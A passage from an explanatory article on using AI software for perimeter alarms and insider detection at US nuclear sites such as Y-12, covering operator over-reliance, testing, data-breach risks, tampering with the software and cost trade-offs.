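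Sites can also reduce the burden on guards by shrinking the area they have to watch. In June 2026 NNSA finished a project at Y-12 that shrank the high-security area, added an entry building and renewed parts of the boundary detection system, according to NNSA's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026). A smaller area usually has a shorter boundary, with fewer places for animals and weather to set off alarms.

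### When operators trust the software too much

When software reduces 150,000 alarms to one, the operator doesn't examine the other 149,999. If the software wrongly rejects an alarm set off by a real intruder, the operator has no reason to look. The danger at Y-12 was different, because the guards there received the alarms and failed to act on them.

Much research shows that people rely on automated advice even when it is wrong, and Baweja and colleagues consider this a serious risk in nuclear security. Many AI systems also can't explain their conclusions well enough for an operator to know when to doubt them. Insider detection could produce the opposite habit, because if only one flag in 57 is right, investigators may start closing cases after a quick glance, including the case of a real insider.

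Managers can deal with both habits by testing people and software together. At the boundary, they can send testers across without warning and have someone review a sample of the alarms the software rejected. For insiders, they can mix staged cases in with the real flags and see whether investigators find them. The software should show which events caused each flag, so an investigator can check them against a work order or ask a supervisor.

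Some experts surveyed by Baweja and colleagues also wanted AI tested realistically against nuclear security needs, because general claims about a product do not show how it will perform at a particular site. One suggested comparing AI with people in the same scenarios to find out where it helps and where it might make security worse. The comparison should also include operators using the software, since an operator who defers to it may do worse than either would alone.

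### A new target for hackers

The data an insider-detection system collects would be valuable to a thief even if the system never caught anyone. To learn what is normal, the system records who works where and when, and it may also record employees' debts, illnesses, complaints and family problems. These records would give someone planning to recruit or threaten an employee much of the information they needed. NNSA's and its contractors' networks have been breached repeatedly, so the records might not stay secret.

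A hacker could also change what the system reports. Baweja and colleagues warn that attackers may try to hide their activity or create false alarms. A false alarm about a loyal guard could take that person off duty, and many false alarms could exhaust the investigators. An employee with access to the system could do the same without hacking it, so the people who run the monitoring also need to be monitored.

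The usual defences are strict limits on access, independent records of every search and change, and deletion of data that security no longer needs. A site can also keep the most sensitive personal files on a separate system and let investigators consult them only after another sign of trouble. This makes the software less powerful because it cannot look for patterns across all the data at once. But it would produce many false alarms even with all the data, so giving up some of that power seems reasonable to limit the loss if hackers get in.

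Software that combines alarms creates a different weakness. A hacker might previously have had to interfere with several sensors that reported separately, but if they all report through the same program, control of that program could silence them all. Backup systems are supposed to prevent this kind of common failure. In September 2025, most of DMA's code was still in development and, according to Russell, not ready for an analysis of its cyber vulnerabilities. The plan was to rewrite it in a more robust programming language and put it through a standard federal security process before that analysis.

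A site could keep a separate connection from the sensors to the alarm station, so that an operator could use the sensors directly if the software failed or looked wrong. The nuisance alarms would then return, and the site would need enough guards to deal with them. Horowitz raises a similar problem with physical damage: an attacker might disable a sensor in a single act. The loss of the sensor could serve as an alarm, but the guards would still need another way to see where the attack was coming from.

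Cost may lead sites to give up physical barriers they should keep. Sandia estimates that a boundary built around DMA would cost 40% less than a traditional one at a small reactor, partly because it would need one fence instead of two and no lights for detecting intruders. Civil reactors in the US would need exemptions from the rules to make some of these changes. A weapons store that kept both fences would save less, but thieves would still have to get through them if a hacker had stopped the software from detecting intruders.
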